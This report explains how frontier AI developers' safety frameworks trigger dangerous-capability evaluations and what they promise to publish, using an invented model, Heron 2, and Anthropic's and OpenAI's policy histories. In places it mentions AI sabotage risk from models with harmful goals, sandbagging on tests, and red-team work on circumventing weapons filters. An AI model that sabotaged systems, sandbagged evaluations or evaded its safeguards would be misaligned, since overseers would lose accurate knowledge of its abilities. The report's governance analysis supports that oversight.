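# When Safety Evaluations Triggered by AI Developers' Frameworks Must Be Made Public

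## What is a triggered safety evaluation, and what could be published about it?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do about the risks it finds. Among the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, Anthropic works under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The companies wrote these documents themselves and change them often. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since issuing version 3.0 in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Each company states in its framework when it will test a model, and covers what it will tell the public about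 the tests in separate, often narrower clauses.

The frameworks cover a short list of dangers. Google's list has chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. For each danger, the company defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. One of Google's is the ability to do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

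A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how close a model has come to such a threshold. The testers want to know the most the model can do, so testing it through a bare chat window is inadequate. Google tries to give its models the supporting software and extra computing power that a malicious user might supply. It also sets "alert thresholds" a little below its main ones, because a model could otherwise cross a main threshold unnoticed between rounds of testing.

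The trigger is the event or judgment that obliges the developer to run the evaluation. The simplest trigger is a release. Google, for example, assesses a new frontier model before first making it available outside the company, except before some small, low-risk releases to trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, the trigger is a judgment by Google's staff, who repeat the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and they believe the gain could undermine their reasons for calling the model's risk acceptable.

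### From trigger to public document

Suppose a company sells a model called Heron and has just finished training an improved version, Heron 2. Both models are invented, but the steps below follow the general pattern of the real frameworks.

Staff begin by comparing Heron 2 with Heron on ordinary benchmarks. If they judge the improvement small, they run no dangerous-capability tests, so there are no results to publish. Outsiders would learn of the judgment only if the company chose to announce it, and they couldn't tell a mistaken judgment from a correct one. In this example, the staff find a large improvement, so the trigger applies.

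Next, in the evaluation, testers have Heron 2 try to break into 20 simulated company networks. It gets into 14, compared with five for Heron. If training continues during the tests, the published score will be for an earlier saved state of the model (a "checkpoint"), which differs from the version customers will get. If the company publishes the score without the number of attempts or the tools the model had, nobody outside the company can tell whether 14 is a lot.

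The testers now write a capability report for the people who will decide. It includes the scores and any doubts about them. For example, the testers may have run out of time, or may think a better-equipped attacker would have reached 17. If the model appears dangerous, the decision-makers also receive a safeguards report with the case that the model's protections are sufficient. Outsiders usually have to rely on whatever summary of these reports the company provides. At Anthropic, for instance, internal criticism of a draft risk assessment goes to the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, but Anthropic does not promise to publish that criticism.

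The company then has to decide whether 14 out of 20 means the model has reached a threshold. This formal conclusion is called the determination. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. People can disagree about a determination, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Heron 2's makers conclude that it falls short of the threshold for cyberattacks, and they could publish that conclusion in one line without mentioning that the decision was close.

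Companies sometimes publish a determination, even a provisional one. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. It explained that this means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

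After the determination, the company decides whether to sell Heron 2, sell it with restrictions, keep it for its own staff, or stop work on it. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report from February 2025, describes a fixed rule that OpenAI once used to link the determination to this decision. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if the score was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff or systems) and external deployment as separate stages. The distinction matters for publication because, if the company promises a public report only when it releases a model, its own engineers can use Heron 2 every day while the test results remain unpublished.

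The last step is the public document, usually a system card or model card, which describes a model's testing and limits. It may lack detail, be heavily redacted, or come out late. If Heron 2's card appears six weeks after the model goes on sale, the publication lag is 42 days, during which customers have to rely on the company's assurances.

### What there is to disclose

"Publishing the evaluation" can therefore mean several different things, and a company that discloses one of them may keep the rest to itself.

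| What the company could disclose | In Heron 2's case | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a test ran | "We tested for hacking ability" | Ask for the rest |
| The method | 20 networks, the number of attempts, the tools allowed | Judge whether the test was hard enough |
| The result | 14 networks breached | Compare it with other models |
| The reasoning behind the determination | Why 14 falls short of the threshold | Disagree on stated grounds |
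| The safeguards | Filters and account monitoring, with evidence that they work | Judge whether they fit the risk |
| Internal dissent | Two testers thought the model had crossed the line | See how close the call was |
| A decision that no test was needed | A minor update, Heron 2.1, skipped the tests | Question the decision |

Dissent and skipped tests are the easiest to leave out, because a system card without them looks complete.

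Developers have real reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic lists legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy among its grounds for redaction. But these reasons apply much more strongly to some rows of the table than to others. A detailed method for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone build one, but it is hard to see how disclosing that the test took place could.

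### Promises to test and promises to publish

A company can fully keep a promise to evaluate its models without publishing anything. In its framework, Google states without qualification that it assesses new frontier models before their first external release. On disclosure, it says only that it will "aim to" inform governments in certain serious cases and "may also consider" telling other organizations.

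The strength of a commitment to publish depends on its verb. If a company says it "will" publish and then does not, anyone can point to the failure. If it says it "aims to", a critic has to show that it did not try, which is nearly impossible from outside. A company that says it "may" publish has promised nothing, since it was already free to do so. Anthropic uses all three in a single policy: it *will* publish a version of each periodic Risk Report, it *aims* to keep redactions to a minimum, and it *may* tell the public when it confirms that a breach of the policy created a material safety risk.

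Even a commitment that says "will" can be weak if the company controls the condition attached to it. For example, a company that promises "We will publish the results if we determine that Heron 2 has crossed the threshold" can avoid having to publish by determining that Heron 2 has not crossed it.

These promises are all voluntary. Some laws now impose duties as well, and OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to address those in California and the European Union.

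The evaluation matters to people outside the company mainly because the company that decides whether Heron 2 is safe enough to sell also earns money from selling it. A bank that runs its software on Heron 2 has to rely on that decision, and so do people who never use the model but could be harmed by an attack made with it. When 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Both remarks appear in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments*.

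### The White House and Seoul commitments

The public promises go back to July 21, 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules*, 2023). OpenAI reproduced the full text in *Moving AI governance forward*. Under the sixth commitment, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave).

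This explicitly names evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but companies need to include them only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company decides for itself what is responsible.

The promise covers only public releases, so a model that stays inside the company is exempt. The release must also be "significant", which the text does not define, and the model must be more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", for which the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, practically every flagship model since then is covered. If it means the day of release, a company could release a very capable model slightly behind its best rival's and owe no report. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for a second round of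 signatories that September, instead compares the new model with the signing company's own most advanced model. Under that version, rivals' models no longer affect whether a report is due, but a new model weaker than the company's best is still exempt.

The 2023 text also sets no deadline, so a company can release a model before publishing the report on it and still comply. In its 2025 progress report, OpenAI presented its system cards as its reporting under the commitments and listed cards for GPT-4o, o1, Sora and other systems. It promised to publish a card for deep research, a tool some customers already had, before it expanded access.

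The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on May 21, 2024, at the AI summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. All three companies signed, and more organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces under the same title (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first six, the signatories agree to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before and during training where appropriate, set thresholds for intolerable risk, check whether a model has breached them, and assign responsibility for this work inside the company.

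Paragraph VII covers publication. The signatories will "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", unless doing so might "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate" to the benefit to society. The wording leaves the size of this exception unclear. If "disproportionate" applies to both risk and commercial information, a company should weigh any added risk against the public's interest in knowing. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however slight, would justify withholding information.

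A company that withholds information from the public on these grounds "should still" share more detail with trusted actors, including the government of the country where it is headquartered, "as appropriate". The text does not specify what that government should receive, or when. Belfield (2025) addressed part of that question in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*.

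The Seoul commitments cover far more of a model's life than the White House commitments, but they are much vaguer about what the public gets. Suppose Heron 2 is the most powerful model in the world. Under the White House commitments, its maker must publish a report that includes the safety evaluations it ran if it releases the model, but not if it keeps the model for its own engineers. Under the Seoul commitments, the company must provide some transparency in either case, but only about "implementation", and a general account of its testing process, without the 14 out of 20 result, might be enough. The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed a list of current best practices, including public reporting of capabilities and limitations, but the list does not repeat the White House sentence about including safety evaluations.

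The Seoul text sets only one firm deadline. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists six organizations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the commitments but had not published a framework when it compiled the list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published theirs. The Seoul text leaves details such as which results to publish and how soon to each company's framework.

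## What does Anthropic promise to publish, and when?

Anthropic has used two systems of disclosure. Between October 2024 and February 2026, it tied publication to model releases. Staff reported on what a model could do, the leadership decided which protections it needed, and Anthropic published a summary when it released the model to customers. Since then, its main promise has been to publish, every three to six months, one long assessment of the risks from its models, including some that it does not sell.

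### Reports on single models

The older system began with version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, and had changed little by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Before testing a model in full, staff checked whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model they had fully tested. A model qualified if its scores on relevant tests had risen at least as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would normally raise them, or if six months of improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order full testing. A model that met none of these conditions needed no further tests, so there was no report to summarize.

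Full testing ended in a Capability Report, which contained the findings, a deployment recommendation, and an argument that the model was still far enough below each capability threshold. To make that argument, staff had to test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and forecast how much better it would score by the next round of testing. If they could not support the argument, the company had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

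Anthropic groups its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When version 2.2 took effect, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. ASL-3 adds tougher measures against misuse and model theft. Before selling a model that needed ASL-3, staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that these measures worked. For instance, they had to show that testers posing as realistic attackers were very unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model.

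The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received each report and made the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then received the decision, the report and any feedback on it before the company went ahead. Ordinary staff got summaries, and a smaller group saw nearly complete versions so they could point out technical problems.

Anthropic promised to "publicly release key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", except for sensitive details. This included "summaries of related Capability and Safeguards reports when we deploy a model". Anthropic made a firm commitment by writing "will", but it set no minimum for what a summary must contain. If Heron 2 had been an Anthropic model, the summary could have been a page reporting that it breached 14 of 20 networks or a sentence reporting only that it fell short of the threshold.

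The promise also depended on deployment. In a footnote, Anthropic said that if it did not deploy a model publicly, it would "likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity". Anthropic therefore did not commit to publishing anything about a model it kept internal, and its commitment to share the details with the government was not firm. It did promise, without qualification, to notify a government entity whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protections.

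In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to periodically release information about possible breaches of the policy. It had already disclosed some in an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had badly underestimated the model was low, and noted that it had recorded the weakness in its internal Capability Report. A public summary could easily omit such a weakness, and readers would then mistake the score for the model's true limit.

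### Claude Opus 4: protections without a verdict

Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 protections. These are required for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and use them. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic explained that it could no longer clearly rule out that ability, as it had for every earlier model, but had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It ruled out a need for ASL-4, and it kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at ASL-2.

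Anthropic had allowed for this situation in version 2.2, where it wrote that there might be a substantial period when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk. During that period, Anthropic had the same duties as if it had determined that the model had reached the threshold, including writing a Safeguards Report and publishing a summary of it. The company therefore could not avoid these duties by leaving the question undecided.

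Anthropic published the announcement, a report on the new protections, and a system card with evaluation results for both models. Outsiders could therefore see at launch what the company had tested, what it had decided, and what it was still unsure of. Anthropic kept the complete internal reports and the staff's feedback on them private.

Anthropic had also changed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, which they could do without stealing the model, and that few employees could steal it. The public knows about the change because the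 policy includes a log of its changes.

### The sabotage reports

By early 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would need a written case that identified the most immediate risks from models with harmful goals of their own and explained how the company had reduced them. In February, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

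When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, it promised a sabotage risk report on every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic had tried out this kind of report in a 2025 pilot, which relied largely on evidence up to August 20 of that year (Anthropic, 2025). It published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10, 2026, shortly after the model's launch.

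Outsiders can check this promise more easily than the one about the threshold, because anyone can compare a new model with Opus 4.5 on public benchmarks. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace Anthropic's junior researchers, which only Anthropic can judge.

Anthropic redacted text from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report because it would either directly increase the risk of misuse or expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so. The second reason resembles the exception in the Seoul commitments, and it requires Anthropic to weigh its commercial interest against the public's interest in knowing. METR reviewed a version with five passages that are missing from the public one, and Anthropic's technical employees could also read the redacted text.

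### Version 3 and the Risk Report

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. Its main reason was competition. Under the earlier policy, it had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It had also found fixed lists of required controls too rigid, and thought it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it also wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

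The new policy still has capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry, but it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It does firmly commit to publishing Risk Reports.

Version 3.1, from April 2, clarified the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.2, from April 29, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Version 3.3, from May 26, changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and the rules for reports issued between the regular ones. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8.

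| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public document | Summaries of the reports on a model | Risk Report | Risk Report |
| Timing | When Anthropic deploys the model | Every 3–6 months | Every 3–6 months, describing the situation up to 30 days before publication |
| Models used only internally | Details "likely" go to the US government | Covered if Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models | Covered if Anthropic determines that certain risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report |
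| Redactions | Sensitive details omitted | Four listed reasons, with others possible | The same, and Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists |
| Staff who see the full text | A subset, with minimal redactions | All regular-clearance staff | At least 200 employees |

A Risk Report must contain much more than the old summaries did. For every model the report covers, Anthropic must give the evaluation results, describe the protections and how well they work, and discuss whether the model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Finally, it must review its previous report and describe any noteworthy cases in which its protections changed or departed from what it had told readers.

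Since version 3.4, each Risk Report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model publicly available on that date. Including anything newer is optional. Anthropic explained that it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards and did not want to rush to add last-minute developments.

The rules for internal models have become narrower. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover an internal model if Anthropic determined that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models in any of the policy's four risk areas. Under version 3.4, only two of those areas count, high-stakes misalignment (roughly, the sabotage problem described above) and automated research. Anthropic would therefore not have to include an internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but no more dangerous than the public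 models in those two areas, even though thieves could steal and misuse it. Under both versions, Anthropic must include any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Version 3 also weakened the link between a release and a public document. Anthropic says it publishes a system card with each model release, but version 3.4 does not promise this. It contains a narrower duty that applies to models Anthropic judges to be significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed in public. The policy also no longer includes the old triggers for full testing (the fourfold increase and the six months) or the unqualified promise to notify the government.

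### When the 30 days begin

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has publicly analyzed in the areas of chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research. The second is when it determines that a model used internally could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of any model it has publicly analyzed for those risks. In the second situation, it must publish within 30 days.

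Those 30 days start when the company makes its determination, not when it first uses the model. Suppose Heron 2's maker adopts the same rule, and its engineers start using Heron 2 on day 0. If the company concludes on day 40 that the model is significantly riskier than anything it has described in public, the analysis is due by day 70. If it never reaches that conclusion, no analysis is due, however long the engineers use the model.

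Anthropic has set no deadline for making the determination, and it does not promise to announce when it has assessed a model and found nothing significant. Version 2.2 was firmer about timing. Testing and the decision that followed were "ideally" to finish within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. So an outsider who sees no analysis of an internal model cannot tell whether Anthropic found nothing significant, is still assessing the model, or has not started.

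The regular reports only partly fill the gap. Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on August 14, 2026, with a coverage date of July 15. If its engineers started using a new model on July 16, the first report required to cover it would be the next one, due by mid-February 2027, almost seven months later. Even then, the requirement would apply only if Anthropic had determined that the model met the conditions or was already using it for large-scale autonomous research.

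The rule helps prevent delay by requiring Anthropic to compare each new internal model with the models it has already analyzed in public, not just with the model's immediate predecessor. If Anthropic improved an internal model in ten small steps, each insignificant on its own, it would still have to publish once it recognized that the total improvement was significant.

### Redactions

Anthropic's policy gives four reasons for redacting a Risk Report (law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy), but says that reasons "include but are not limited to" these. The intellectual property reason is very broad, covering trade secrets and "other confidential business information" without requiring Anthropic to weigh secrecy against the public benefit. Anthropic said it had weighed the two in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and it stated this test again in another risk report under version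 3, so its practice may be stricter than the policy requires.

Version 3.4 added a duty to disclose the existence of each redaction. Anthropic also "aims" to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many of these reasons will be very general. This is a modest improvement, because readers, including journalists and legislators, can ask about a passage they know is missing. Anthropic says its first Risk Report already met this standard. That report's table of contents does include an entry reading "[Appendix redacted]", though it does not identify the appendix's subject.

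In the same revision, Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to the full report. Under version 3.0, all regular-clearance staff could read it. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the need to keep some very sensitive information within a smaller group. The policy guards against excessive secrecy partly by letting many employees compare the full report with the public one and object if the public version is misleading. The change indirectly affects the public because fewer employees can now make that comparison.

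### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first under version 3, is just over 100 pages long. Anthropic said it covers all its models, including those it ran only internally, but most of the analysis concerns Opus 4.6. The report discusses some others more briefly, such as a variant of Opus 4.6 that refused fewer requests and a model called Claude Gov.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risk from sabotage, and the risk of helping people make known types of chemical or biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of helping people make novel types as "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far passed a cost-benefit test for society as a whole.

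The public text was still subject to change. METR reviewed the part on automated research and published two versions of its review in May. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other anticipated changes to the public version. It therefore matters which version of a Risk Report a reader relies on.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is far longer, at 186 pages. Anthropic published it just within the six-month limit and used the full 30 days allowed between the coverage date and publication. The report has a section on how it covers unreleased models and includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

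It also disclosed two models that Anthropic had not released. It described one of them, "Model 2", as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a model Anthropic had launched in June (quoted by AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*). *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, a 2026 article by Lü Qian for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work and had no plans to release it. Version 2.2 would not have required Anthropic to tell the public about such a model.

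The report also included figures for Model 2, which scored 62.8% on an internal test of 449 real research and development problems from Anthropic, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. That estimate lets readers see how far below the threshold Anthropic thinks its models are, and argue about where the threshold should be. Anthropic also acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress, which makes any future determination harder to check against a score.

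According to Lü, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI models.

The most striking disclosure concerned the classifiers, which are filters that stop Claude from giving dangerous biological information and a central part of the ASL-3 protections. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting meant only for internal use accidentally switched them off for about 50,000 outside contractors. In the Next Web article *Anthropic Risk Report*, Constantin (2026) put the number of unfiltered exchanges at 133 million. The same setting had turned off logging, so normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence that anyone had misused the models.

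The gap opened in the month Anthropic activated ASL-3 and was still open in February 2026, when the company rated the risk from known types of weapons as "very low but not negligible". The public description of the safeguards was therefore wrong for a large group of users. Anthropic apparently did not know this, so no publication rule could have revealed it in February. But version 3 requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, and the public learned of this one six months later.

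### Did version 3 improve disclosure?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, called the Risk Reports valuable for transparency, along with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that version 3 also introduced. But it cautioned that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. The roadmap has produced some visible results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its own goals on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's weapons filters as the outside participants in its paid bug-hunting program, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

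Mowshowitz was initially skeptical of the Risk Reports, but wrote after the August report that he had been wrong. He found that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Besides the missing filters, the August report covered unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and several mistakes in training. His approval depends on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody can confirm from the public text.

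The case against version 3 has more to do with what happens when a model becomes dangerous. Under version 2.2, if a model crossed a threshold, or Anthropic could not rule that out, the company had to strengthen its protections, write a report justifying them, publish a summary of that report, and notify the government. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to discuss in its next Risk Report whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its protections meet the standard it recommends to the industry. It could report that they do not and still comply with the policy's rules on publication. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

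Anthropic's older promises were conditional, however. In a footnote to version 2.2, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. GovAI thought that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

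That is a fair defense of giving up a promise to pause, but it is much less convincing for promises to publish. Competition gives a company little reason to stop publishing a short summary of a model's test results at launch, and Anthropic still publishes system cards. It could have added the Risk Reports and kept its old commitment to publish a summary with every deployment.

Anthropic has also changed the thresholds. In version 3.0, a model would cross the automated-research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 has a more detailed definition, under which models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed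 up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic argued that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this had proved hard to define.

That definition is defensible, but its timing looks suspicious. It took effect on July 8, a week before the coverage date of the August report, in which Anthropic judged that AI had substantially accelerated its research without doubling the overall pace. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold, or find another way around it, whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would prefer them to honor thresholds even then, because a commitment does little to bind developers if they drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

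METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low. But it was less sure than Anthropic about where the models stood, and considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own determination is still the deciding one.

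## What does OpenAI promise to publish, and for which models?

OpenAI still ties publication to releases, as Anthropic did until February 2026, but it is hard to tell which releases count. OpenAI issued versions of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and April 2025. It added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and in August 2026 it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

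### The scorecard

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was built around a scorecard with four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. OpenAI would rate the model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both with and without safety measures. In cybersecurity, a model counted as medium if it made attackers, say, more than twice as fast at key tasks. One way to reach critical was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, in all software projects, without human help.

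OpenAI planned to run the tests before, during and after training, often enough to catch any real change in capability. A major algorithmic breakthrough would always trigger them, as would a more than twofold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Neither trigger depended on a release, so the scorecard would have covered unreleased models.

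OpenAI mostly promised to share the results with people inside the company. A Preparedness team would update the scorecard and send a monthly report to the leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. Staff could see reports and decisions, with redactions. Independent auditors would check the evaluations at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or when the leadership or board asked. OpenAI did not promise to publish the scorecard, the monthly reports or the audits.

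The scorecard section of OpenAI's framework contained only an invented example, with "X%" in place of real results. A reader could easily have expected real ones, because OpenAI called the framework a "living document" and described the section as the place where "we will indicate our current assessments". The example listed the tests behind each rating, such as whether biologists wrote better instructions for developing a dangerous agent when they had GPT as well as a search engine.

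OpenAI published ratings in its system cards. In the December 2024 card for o1, it rated the model medium for CBRN threats and persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Medium was the highest score OpenAI allowed for a release, so readers could see how close o1 was to the limit.

OpenAI did not always publish a system card when it released a product, and it published the one for its deep research tool later. According to the *Deep research system card*, OpenAI ran its Preparedness evaluations before releasing the tool to Pro customers and did more testing before widening access.

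### What replaced the scorecard

The scorecard became the Capabilities Report in version 2, announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. It kept "High", for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", for models that create a threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also stopped giving models a second rating with their safety measures in place, because it now considered that method flawed. It chose to assess each safeguard separately instead.

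With fewer levels, the public learns less about models below High. Under the beta, the system card could show that a model was more dangerous than its predecessor by moving it from low to medium. Under version 2, both models would be below High, and readers would have to work out from individual test scores whether the danger had grown. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, an example of the new style, reports that the company decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, one of the models in the GPT-5 system, as High in biology and chemistry.

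OpenAI also changed the categories it tracks, which are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from the framework and will handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological threats became a "Research Category", along with several others such as sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on tests). For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to share summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible", a weaker promise than the one it makes for the three tracked categories.

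OpenAI also weakened its promise of audits. It now brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. It does not promise to publish their findings.

### From test to decision

Under version 2, OpenAI begins by deciding whether the framework applies at all. Section 3.2 covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. OpenAI gives several examples:

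- every frontier model that it plans to release
- AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones that only its own staff use
- big changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it
- updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Outsiders will find this trigger harder to check than the one in the beta, because only OpenAI knows what it considered plausible. Under the beta, they could at least try to estimate whether OpenAI had doubled its effective compute.

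OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on covered models before deployment. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Like Google and Anthropic, OpenAI tries to draw out the most the model can do, but it treats the result as a minimum because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

OpenAI turned to automated tests because it was releasing models more often. The technology news site The Decoder noted that version 2 came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, responded that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

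The scores go into a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to interpret them. After reading it, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. A high score alone does not determine the group's conclusion, because it also considers other evidence, including how reliable the tests are.

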